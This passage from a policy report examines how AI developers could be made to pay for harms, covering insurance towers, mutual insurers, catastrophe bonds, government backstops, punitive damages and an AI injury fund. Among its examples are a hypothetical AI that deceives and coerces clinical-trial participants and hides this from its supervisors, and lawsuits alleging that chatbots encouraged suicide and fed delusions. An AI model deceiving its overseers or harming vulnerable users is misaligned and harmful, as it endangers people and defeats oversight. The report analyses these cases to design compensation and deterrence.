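Under this plan, the developer pays the premium, the insurer pays claims up to the policy limit, and the developer owes the rest up to the cap. This gives the insurer a reason to monitor the developer. But most of the promised money could still go unpaid if the developer became insolvent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop at $500 million, which is only 0.25% of a $200 billion cap.

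Trout's claim about care is plausible for a firm that would be bankrupt long before its liability reached $200 billion, but he does not measure how developers respond to different caps. Frontier developers are also growing richer, so a cap that exceeds a company's wealth today may protect part of that wealth in a few years. Exclusive liability would also leave a business that uses a model recklessly with less to fear from the people it harms.

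### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

If ordinary insurers won't sell enough cover, developers could insure one another through the kind of mutual Trout favours. The mutual would return any surplus to them, and they could lend it engineers who understand the technology. They would also have a reason to pay for safety research that benefits them all.

The nuclear industry has such an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). After Three Mile Island, regulators worried that an operator might be unable to pay to clean up its own site. They now require at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance at each site, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice.

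The institute has influence over power companies. In a case Trout describes, a company ignored its warnings, so the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Studies of the institute credit it with considerable success. However, the companies also always faced a government regulator that could punish them, so the record supports industry inspection only when a regulator backs it.

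NEIL's clean-up insurance pays for work on the operator's own site. An AI mutual that also covered harm to third parties would take on a larger and less predictable commitment. It would also have far fewer members. Raising $15 billion takes about $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take $3 billion from each of five developers. Trout and colleagues suggest the mutual work with traditional insurers but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

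An AI mutual could fail in other ways too. A flaw in a technique that every developer uses could harm all the members at once, so they would have to pay claims on one another's policies when each was already in trouble. Members might also choose lenient inspectors to protect themselves. Electric companies mostly served separate regions, but AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show a rival's engineers how their next model works.

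### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes a plan called shared residual liability. A frontier developer that caused a catastrophe would first pay what it could, and the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each one was. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails. They charge the surviving insurers for some of its unpaid claims.

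Suppose there are five developers, and Firm A causes $100 billion of harm but can pay only $60 billion. The other four owe the remaining $40 billion. The table divides that amount according to invented risk scores and shows how the division would change if Firm C had halved its score before the accident.

| Firm | Original score | Original payment | Payment if C halves its score |
|---|---|---|---|
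| B | 40 | $16 billion | $18.8 billion |
| C | 30 | $12 billion | $7.1 billion |
| D | 20 | $8 billion | $9.4 billion |
| E | 10 | $4 billion | $4.7 billion |

Firm C would save $4.9 billion by becoming safer. The plan also gives the other four firms a reason to care about A's safety. If A has a 1% chance each year of causing this accident, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to society, but only $300 million to A, because A can't lose more than its $60 billion. The other four would save $200 million between them. If the safeguard cost $400 million, A would not buy it alone, but its rivals could contribute $150 million and everyone would be better off.

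Friedman thinks firms would also agree on outside audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. He believes antitrust law would probably allow this cooperation, but suggests an explicit exemption in the statute to remove any doubt.

Moral hazard is a reasonable worry, because A might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman proposes charging the rivals only when A has run out of money, so that A loses everything it would have lost without the plan. But bankrupting A might be a mistake if A was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful company would buy what was left of it. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, and suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan that A must repay.

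The risk scores may be a more serious weakness. Friedman proposes basing them on computing power, the size of a firm's models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but they mainly measure how large a developer is. A firm that doubled its spending on monitoring would still owe the same share, so the scores would give it no incentive to take more care. The formula would need to include evidence of care, such as independent audit results.

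The plan also assumes that the other firms can pay when A cannot. A catastrophe severe enough to bankrupt one frontier developer could make investors abandon the rest. If Firm E could pay only $1 billion of the $4 billion it owed, B, C and D would have to pay the missing $3 billion, or the victims would not receive it. And if courts seldom held A liable, its rivals would have little to fear from its conduct.

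### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money instead. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass part of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier developers.

A developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors would buy it, and the company would hold their money as collateral in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which serves as the premium. If a disaster specified in the bond (the trigger) occurred, some or all of the collateral would go towards claims, and the investors would lose that money. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended. Because the collateral would be set aside in advance, nobody would have to collect it from a firm in trouble after the disaster.

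The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would also want an extra return for taking on such an uncertain risk, which the proposal puts at four to six times the expected loss, or 8% to 12%. The coupon would total 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

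The choice of trigger decides how well the bond works:

- **A court award** ties payment to harm for which the developer is liable, but victims might wait years for it.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power, allows a faster payment. However, the event might occur without serious harm, or serious harm might occur without the event.
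- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but they also weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it would be to define the event that triggers a payout. A trigger low enough to cover that breach might have paid out for modest damage. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This would make the money more secure, but victims would not receive it much sooner.

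Investors would have a reason to examine a developer before buying its bond, and the proposal would raise the coupon for developers with poor scores on an independent safety index. But Trout and colleagues doubt that outsiders know enough about frontier developers to price the bonds well. Someone would still have to do the testing and auditing that an insurer does, and investors could not order a developer to change its methods after buying its bond.

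Even $500 million would cover only 1.25% of the harm in a $40 billion disaster. AI Frontiers hopes the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. One obstacle is that a hurricane seldom causes a stock market crash, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall. Investors would lose on the bond just as their other investments lost value. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the cost would reduce their profit from the bond.

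### A government backstop

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a stated amount. The main recent American precedent is terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and destroyed property account for only $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear. Insurers added to the damage by withdrawing cover, which left borrowers unable to meet their lenders' insurance requirements. This halted major building projects and grounded commercial aircraft.

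Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, although businesses don't have to buy it. After an attack, the Treasury would pay part of the insurers' losses. The programme has helped to keep terrorism cover available, but according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), it has never had to pay a claim. Its ability to pay is therefore untested, like that of the second nuclear layer.

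A backstop can also disappear at short notice. The terrorism programme lapsed briefly in December 2014. According to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators then took effect automatically. Policyholders lost their terrorism cover immediately and without notice. AI insurers also have exclusions on file, so a lapse in an AI backstop could have the same result. The present terrorism law expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034, according to the American Public Power Association, and a group of senators offered the extension as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

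Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear approach, in which operators pay first, and report that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue. But Trout notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government based its nuclear fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more carefully.

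His proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would therefore charge developers a risk-based fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. Suppose developers and their insurers would pay the first $200 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, and the government the remaining $800 billion. The fee should be $80 million if the training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster, and $800 million if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

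To estimate the chance, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would pay more for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. For example, if the experts predicted that 15% of them would put a certain risk above 1%, and 30% did, those 30% would earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they would usually expect their honest answer to be the one that is more common than predicted.

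A developer could earn more by understating the risk than it would lose in bonuses. Trout proposes excluding each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee, and fining developers that coordinate their answers. He admits that the method needs more testing. Experts who answer honestly may also agree on an estimate that is badly wrong, since none of them has seen an AI catastrophe.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects several developers support. A project's total budget would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the total would be $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula rewards research useful to the whole industry, though developers could cheat by supporting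 one another's pet projects.

Under a backstop, taxpayers bear the largest losses, so public officials gain a reason to monitor developers. Trout argues that taxpayers bear this risk already, because no government could convincingly promise to abandon disaster victims or a vital industry. An explicit backstop at least lets the government charge for its protection and demand safeguards in return. But developers could lobby for low fees and weak conditions, and officials could give in because the disaster might not happen while they were in office.

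### Large damages after a near miss

Weil would rather make developers pay before a catastrophe, when they still have money. He proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Hanson's formula for heavy damages has a similar purpose, but it is based on the number of warning signs, while Weil would have the court estimate the danger directly.

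In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm was therefore $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive a further $20 million.

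American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. Here the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules but that legislation would be quicker and clearer.

Trout objects that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process and that courts' estimates of the risk would vary wildly. If the court in Weil's example had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $20 billion. A developer might then decide that money was better spent on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil replies that any safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how a particular system failed.

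The same uncertainty makes the risk harder to insure. An insurer might be able to estimate a $10 million claim from the trial, but not whether a jury would add $200 million or $20 billion in punitive damages. It would have to charge for that possibility or exclude it from coverage. Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting or barring punitive damages could make AI liability more insurable, though they acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether society would be better off.

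Trout gives priority to predictable liability, which makes it easier to buy cover and so to compensate victims. Weil's damages would put more pressure on developers, which is his priority, but they would give clinical trial victims $20.1 million each and leave the victims of an actual catastrophe with no additional fund. If insurers refused to cover the damages, the compulsory insurance he wants would also lose much of its benefit, because insurers would have no reason to look for signs of a future catastrophe.

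The method depends on near misses being common enough. In the example, the damages equal the expected harm only if every use of such a system leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the developer's expected punitive bill would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. A court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but many developers could not pay $20 billion. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his approach fails for dangers that give no warning. He adds that developers might move to countries with weaker liability laws.

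Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger, as Weil concedes in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the damages largely on how closely each kind of accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers save the most by fixing problems that contribute to both. This is sensible, but the court would have to estimate another number that nobody has measured.

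### When nobody is left to pay

All these funds depend on institutions surviving the disaster. The pandemic that Friedman uses for comparison cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, almost 1,000 times as much as the nuclear tower could pay for an accident at one reactor. A rich government might borrow or tax enough to help many victims of such a disaster. But a catastrophe could destroy the courts that decide claims, the markets in which a fund holds its assets, or the government behind the final promise. Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof against a risk to humanity's existence.

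No fund can compensate people for harm that destroys the institutions meant to pay them. But payments due before such a disaster can still affect a developer's choices. For example, if a developer can cut its fee from $80 million to $40 million by halving the risk, it has a reason to do so, even if the government could never pay the claims. The fee would protect third parties only to the extent that it led the developer to make the system safer or cancel the training run.

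## Getting compensation to the most vulnerable

Most injuries blamed on AI so far are far smaller than the disasters a coverage tower is built for, and a frontier developer could pay for them. Anthropic's 2025 revenue averaged about $12.6 million a day, so a $5 million award would have taken less than half a day's revenue. Victims still struggle to get anyone to pay, and those with little money, little proof or no access to the right court struggle most.

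### Who is most exposed

Children and people in distress are at risk from chatbots because chatbots are always available, tend to agree with them and can replace the people who might notice that something is wrong. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, write that the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states also object that some models flatter users and imitate human emotion, which the states see as a way of making people dependent.

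Adults are at risk too. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who had told the chatbot about his mental health struggles before he took his own life. Although users like Gordon are not strictly third parties, they have little more say than bystanders in how a developer designs its chatbot.

A cyberattack can harm hospital patients who don't use AI themselves. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, forcing the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in that attack, but an AI agent could cause the same kind of delay. A patient's family would then have to find out whose agent it was, while the hospital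 held most of the evidence.

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies rely on, and AI can cause them to lose time rather than wages. In January 2026 the makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because they were receiving so many worthless reports, many written with AI. A volunteer who spends 200 unpaid hours on such reports, or on repairs after an AI agent's attack, has no lost salary to claim. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant and no injury or damaged property.

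People outside the developer's home country may have no practical way to sue it. Workers whose jobs disappear usually have no legal claim in any country, because replacing a worker with a machine is rarely illegal.

### One family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven legal claims, including strict liability for a defective product, negligence and wrongful death.

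The Raines' first obstacle is proving that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A history of suicidal thoughts makes a person more vulnerable to bad advice, but it also makes cause harder to prove, so the most vulnerable people may be the least likely to win compensation.

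The Raines had their son's chat logs, but other families may not know the password to a relative's account. Only the company can show how it tested a model or why it removed a safeguard, and it may also withdraw the model from public use. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the death of Wan Bowen, a woman with epilepsy who died around 12 February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents say ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping. OpenAI withdrew the model in question, GPT-4o, from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after her probable date of death.

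A family must also persuade the court that the law it relies on applies to a chatbot. Strict product liability covers only products, and K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that one court treated a mass-marketed chatbot app as a product at an early stage of a case. But Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs amended their suits, but OpenAI again asked for dismissal, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (25 November 2026).

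The Florida plaintiffs include families of people who were shot, so they are third parties. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, a bystander could be worse off than a user, because the bystander is harmed through the actions of a criminal, who usually has no money to compensate them.

### Cost and delay

Lawyers for injured people in America commonly work for a share of the award and receive nothing if they lose. Suppose a case costs $500,000 to prepare, has a 25% chance of success, and earns the lawyer 40% of any award, out of which the lawyer pays the expenses. If *V* is the award, the lawyer breaks even only if

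0.25 × 0.40 × *V* ≥ $500,000

so the award has to be at least $5 million. A family with a strong claim for $200,000 would not find a lawyer on those terms.

Families can each spend less on a lawsuit by sharing the work. If 12 families split $400,000 of common costs and each case needs another $100,000 of its own, the cost per family falls to about $133,000 and the smallest worthwhile award to about $1.3 million. California courts can bring similar cases together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected terabytes of records and depositions from many company officials and experts.

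Coordination can also delay a family that is ready to proceed. The Raines opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. The judge then put all 12 cases on hold until a trial judge was appointed for the coordinated proceeding. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several families, expected three more cases to join. As of early December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, there was no public report of a verdict in their case.

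A family can settle earlier. Character.AI, a rival chatbot company, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. But a family that urgently needs money for a funeral or treatment has less bargaining power than a company that can wait years. Private settlements also seldom produce a ruling that would help the next family.

### Arbitration, exclusions and foreign courts

OpenAI's terms of use send many disputes with American customers to a private arbitrator, who decides without a jury and usually without publishing the result. Customers can opt out at first, but few read the terms when they sign up. Such a clause is hardest to enforce against someone who never accepted it. For example, Suzanne Adams was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly fed. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that separate lawsuits by her estate and his could continue,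 according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In California, children can also cancel many of their contracts.

Insurance exclusions would matter little to the Raines, since OpenAI can pay a judgment itself. But such exclusions could leave someone injured by a small company's chatbot without compensation.

Foreign victims can sue at home or in the United States, but both options have obstacles. A court at home may have no power over the developer, and even if the victim wins there, an American court has to recognise the judgment before anyone can seize the developer's American assets. If the victim sues in the United States instead, the court may decide that the case belongs in the victim's own country. Several families abroad have nevertheless sued in California, including Wan's parents, who live in China. Law360's *OpenAI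 Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a similar suit by a Canadian mother.

LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claims that, 23 days before he died, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that it warned neither them nor the authorities. Two American organisations represent the Habibs. A family with a less striking case, or no English, would find it much harder to sue.

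State lawsuits avoid some of these obstacles because the state pays the lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix report that similar claims are now before courts in nine states, including Florida, which sued in June. Iowa has added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But a state usually sues for penalties and changes in conduct, so an injured family still has to bring its own claim for most of its losses. A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill to make such claims easier (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The bill would raise a family's chance of winning, but the family would still have to sue.

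### Vaccine injuries

A no-fault fund pays people who qualify without making them prove that anyone was careless. The United States set one up for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so a combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the government, and a specialist judge called a special master decides it.

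The most useful part of the scheme is a table of injuries. If a listed injury begins within a stated time after a listed vaccine, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause unless the government proves otherwise. Someone whose injury is not in the table has to prove that the vaccine caused it, as in an ordinary court. The fund also pays reasonable legal fees, even for most people who lose, so people with small claims can still find a lawyer.

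The fund has paid about 12,000 people since 1988, roughly half of those whose claims it has decided, and has paid out more than $5 billion in all. It is slower than Congress intended. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a claim, not counting permitted pauses, but GAO found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Off-table injuries cause part of the delay because the two sides use experts to argue over the cause, much as they would in a lawsuit.

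A separate American programme for Covid-19 vaccines shows how badly a no-fault scheme can work. Claimants must apply within one year of vaccination, get no money for lawyers and cannot appeal to a court. By 2025 the programme had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 Covid-related claims. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but this does little for people who must still prove, without help, what caused their injury.

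### Oil spills at sea

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for spills from tankers. The ship's owner is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size, and must have insurance if the tanker carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. If the damage exceeds the limit or the owner can't pay, a fund covers more of it, up to a second limit. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year in a member country, so the oil industry shares the cost of spills across all member countries.

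After an oil spill, fishermen, hotel owners and governments can claim compensation in the country where the damage occurred, so a Breton fisherman doesn't need to sue in the shipowner's home court. A fund can pay even when nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, provided the claimant proves that the oil came from a tanker. A similar rule would help a hospital patient harmed by an AI agent whose developer nobody can identify.

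After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, about 7,100 claimants asked for nearly €390 million. The shipowner's insurer and the fund paid about 5,900 of them a total of roughly €130 million, a third of the amount claimed. At first the fund paid only half of each approved amount, in case the total exceeded its limit. It began paying in full in 2003.

Claimants also need records of their losses. A hotel can produce its accounts, but someone who gathers shellfish and sells them for cash may have none. The fund can also refuse claims for income from fishing without a required licence. An AI fund would have the same difficulty with volunteers and informal workers.

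### How much a life is worth

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a compensation fund paid for by taxpayers, partly to protect the airlines from lawsuits. Families who accepted its money gave up their right to sue most defendants. The fund's head, Kenneth Feinberg, finished paying within three years, and about 97% of the eligible families took part. Families of foreign and undocumented workers could claim on the same terms as citizens.

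Congress had told Feinberg to take lost earnings into account. He added $250,000 for each death and $100,000 for a spouse and each dependant, then subtracted life insurance and certain other benefits. Final awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million.

Suppose a kitchen worker earned $20,000 a year and a trader $200,000, and each left a spouse and two children and would have worked for another 20 years. Leaving out taxes, insurance and other adjustments, the formula gives:

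| Award | Kitchen worker's family | Trader's family |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Fixed sums | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Total | $950,000 | $4,550,000 |
| Flat award at the same total cost | $2,750,000 | $2,750,000 |

Defenders of the formula argue that it replaces what each family has lost. The trader's family may have had a large mortgage, and a flat award might have persuaded it to reject the fund and sue. But the kitchen worker's family probably had less in savings. Feinberg later concluded that Congress should have paid every family the same amount. When he distributed donations after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the family of each person who died received about $2.2 million.

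An earnings formula works particularly badly for many AI injuries. A 16-year-old has no earnings record, so someone has to guess what he would have earned. The formula gives a volunteer nothing for unpaid work, and a victim in Lebanon would usually get less than one in California for the same injury.

Flat awards can lose value if legislators neglect to update them. The vaccine fund pays $250,000 for a death, the amount Congress set in 1986, and inflation has since reduced its value by about two-thirds. A single payment for every injury would also be unfair, because one survivor may need a few weeks of therapy and another a lifetime of care. The fairest simple rule would pay actual medical costs in full, pay the same inflation-linked sum for every death, and replace lost income subject to a minimum and a maximum.

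### When AI takes a job

A company may usually replace workers with software, provided it respects their contracts and the laws on dismissal. Even if the law gave these workers a claim, it would be hard to tell whether they lost their jobs because of AI, a recession or a bad manager. Job loss is therefore better handled through social insurance that covers workers whatever the cause.

Wage insurance compensates workers who lose a job and take a worse-paid one by giving them part of the difference for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards people for taking a new job. An American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid eligible workers aged 50 or over half of the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worwho went from $50,000 a year to $38,000 could receive $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second, when the payments would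 reach the maximum.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, who were eligible for the programme, with otherwise similar people just under 50, who were not. The older group returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time without a job. The study estimates that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

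This is strong evidence, since a few months' difference in age should have little other effect on a worker's prospects. But it is weaker evidence about a large wave of job losses from AI, because the workers in the study had lost their jobs to trade in an economy that still had other jobs for them. If AI lowered wages across a whole profession, two years of help might only postpone the loss. Wage insurance also does nothing for a graduate who can't find a first job, because there is no old wage to compare with the new one. Congress let the trade programme stop accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

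Several proposals would pay for such support out of AI profits or sales. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, a developer would promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. The threshold might be annual profits of 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than $1 trillion. Developers might agree now because such profits seem remote, but workers could lose their jobs long before any company reached the threshold.

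Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies' revenue instead, at perhaps 3%. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue, that would have raised enough to give the maximum $10,000 to 13,800 workers. A tax on its profits would have raised nothing, because the company made a loss that year. A revenue tax therefore brings in money sooner, though it also taxes unprofitable companies.

Charitable ownership is less dependable. The OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI's shares in the 2025 restructuring, which may make it very rich. But its directors decide how to spend the money, so displaced workers have no right to any of it.

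### An AI injury fund

A fund for people injured by AI could combine the best parts of the vaccine and oil compensation schemes. It would cover death, serious physical or psychiatric injury, and the cost of repairing systems that an AI agent had broken into. Wage insurance would cover job losses, and larger arrangements, like the layered insurance for nuclear accidents, would cover catastrophes.

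Developers would pay a levy on their AI revenue, at a higher rate if their products had caused more successful claims or had failed independent audits. If the industry's revenue were $100 billion and the average rate 0.5%, the fund would collect $500 million a year, enough for 1,000 awards averaging $500,000. In a bad year it could pay part of each award immediately and the rest later, as the oil fund did after the *Erika*.

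The fund would publish a table of harms that trigger compensation, like the one for vaccines. One entry might cover suicide or serious self-harm within 30 days of a conversation in which a chatbot broke published rules for dealing with a user in danger. The fund would presume that the chatbot had contributed, even if the user had been ill before. Another might cover patients injured after an AI agent's attack on a hospital delayed their treatment. Developers would have to hand over the relevant records within 14 days, and a missing record would count in the victim's favour. Anyone in the world could apply, even if nobody knew which model was responsible.

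The fund would pay urgent medical and funeral costs within a month. It would then follow the mixed rule, with a flat sum for each death and limits on payments for lost income. It would pay volunteers a standard hourly rate for repair work, using public records of their changes to the software as evidence.

*The right of recovery.* After paying a victim, the fund could sue the developer to recover the money if the developer had broken a safety duty. Victims could still sue for losses that the fund didn't cover, but could not collect twice for the same loss. Unlike a bereaved family, the fund could afford to wait out a long lawsuit, and it could use the same experts and company records across many lawsuits.

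The Raines would probably have received a decision sooner from such a fund, but it might not have been in their favor. An official would have had to read the conversations and decide whether the chatbot had broken the rules, given that it had also urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. If the table were too narrow, most families would again have to argue about cause, as many vaccine claimants do.

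### Would the fund make developers careless?

The vaccine scheme charges manufacturers a flat tax and gives them strong protection from lawsuits. This is tolerable for vaccines because regulators test them before sale. Frontier AI has no comparable regulator, so a flat levy and a ban on lawsuits would weaken one of the few financial reasons developers have to protect strangers.

Suppose a developer's product injures 100 people a year, each of whom loses $500,000. The developer could spend $8 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the injuries and so prevent $25 million of harm. Perhaps 10 of the 100 victims get compensation if they can only sue, compared with perhaps 60 if there is a fund.

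| Rule | Developer's yearly cost for its injuries | Saving from the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Fund with a flat levy and no lawsuits | Its usual levy | Almost nothing | No |
| Fund that recovers 70% of its payments | $21 million, plus its levy | $10.5 million | Yes |

The right of recovery can therefore make a developer more careful than lawsuits alone would, because far more victims come forward. But the safeguard would be worth buying only if the fund recovered at least 53% of its payments, which might be hard if it had to prove fault and cause each time. Raising the developer's levy as successful claims involving it increased would make up some of the shortfall, as would making the developer strictly liable to the fund. Neither would help if the developer lacked the assets to pay.

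Developers would pass some of the cost on to users. At a rate of 0.5%, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by at most about 10 cents. Users benefit from the product, so it is fairer for them to pay a little than for an injured child's family or a hospital patient to bear the whole loss. A developer with a bad record would find it hard to pass on its higher rate if its rivals were paying less. The burden would be less fair if developers responded by withdrawing free versions, which matter most to people who can't afford a subscription. A levy based on revenue limits that danger, because free users who bring in no revenue don't increase what the developer owes unless someone is hurt.

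## How compliance duties and insurance strengthen or undermine each other

A developer that signs a compliance agreement and also buys insurance will often make the same promise to the regulator and the insurer, such as a promise to monitor its AI agents. The two can then help each other check that it does. But if the insurer can refuse to pay because the developer broke the promise, the people the developer harmed may get nothing.

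### Sharing inspections

An insurer can make a safety duty a condition of cover. Weil points out that aviation insurers have long required airworthy aircraft and qualified pilots. He expects AI insurers to similarly make continued cover depend on fixing any safety problem that arises. If prosecutors softened their position, as they did with Boeing, an insurer would still have a financial reason to enforce the duty.

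Inspections under a compliance agreement can also let insurers offer discounts to smaller customers. An insurer won't spend $60,000 checking a monitor that reduces expected claims by $50,000 a year. But if an inspector has already checked it and the insurer spends $5,000 studying the report, the insurer can afford a discount of up to $45,000.

An insurance claim can reveal a breach. An insurer deciding whether to pay for an incident like the Hugging Face breach would want records from well before the dates OpenAI gave its outside reviewers. The insurer's findings help others only if it shares them, which cyber insurers have often avoided doing. A compliance agreement could require the insurer to report any breach to the regulator.

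The threat of losing cover after an accident is a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm and would then have only $600 million to pay claims. Losing its cover would cost it at most $600 million, or $6 million a year on average. If it saves $20 million a year by leaving its monitors off, it still gains at least $14 million a year on average. The insurer would do better to inspect during the year. If it caught half of all breaches and charged $50 million extra for each, a breach would cost the developer $25 million on average, which is more than the $20 million it saves.

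### A $2 billion claim under two rules

Suppose the accident happens, and a court awards the victims $2 billion. The developer has a $2 billion policy that requires it to keep its monitors running, but it had switched them off. The law might let the insurer refuse the claim, or it might make the insurer pay the victims and then let it recover what it can from the developer.

| | Insurer may refuse | Insurer must pay first |
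|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | $0.6 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer pays | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Insurer loses | Nothing | $1.4 billion |
| Victims' unpaid loss | $1.4 billion | Nothing |

The developer loses the same amount either way, so the pay-first rule protects victims without rewarding the breach. If the developer still had $10 billion, it would pay the full $2 billion under both rules. But if the insurer could refuse, the victims might wait years for the developer's money while the two companies argued about the monitors.

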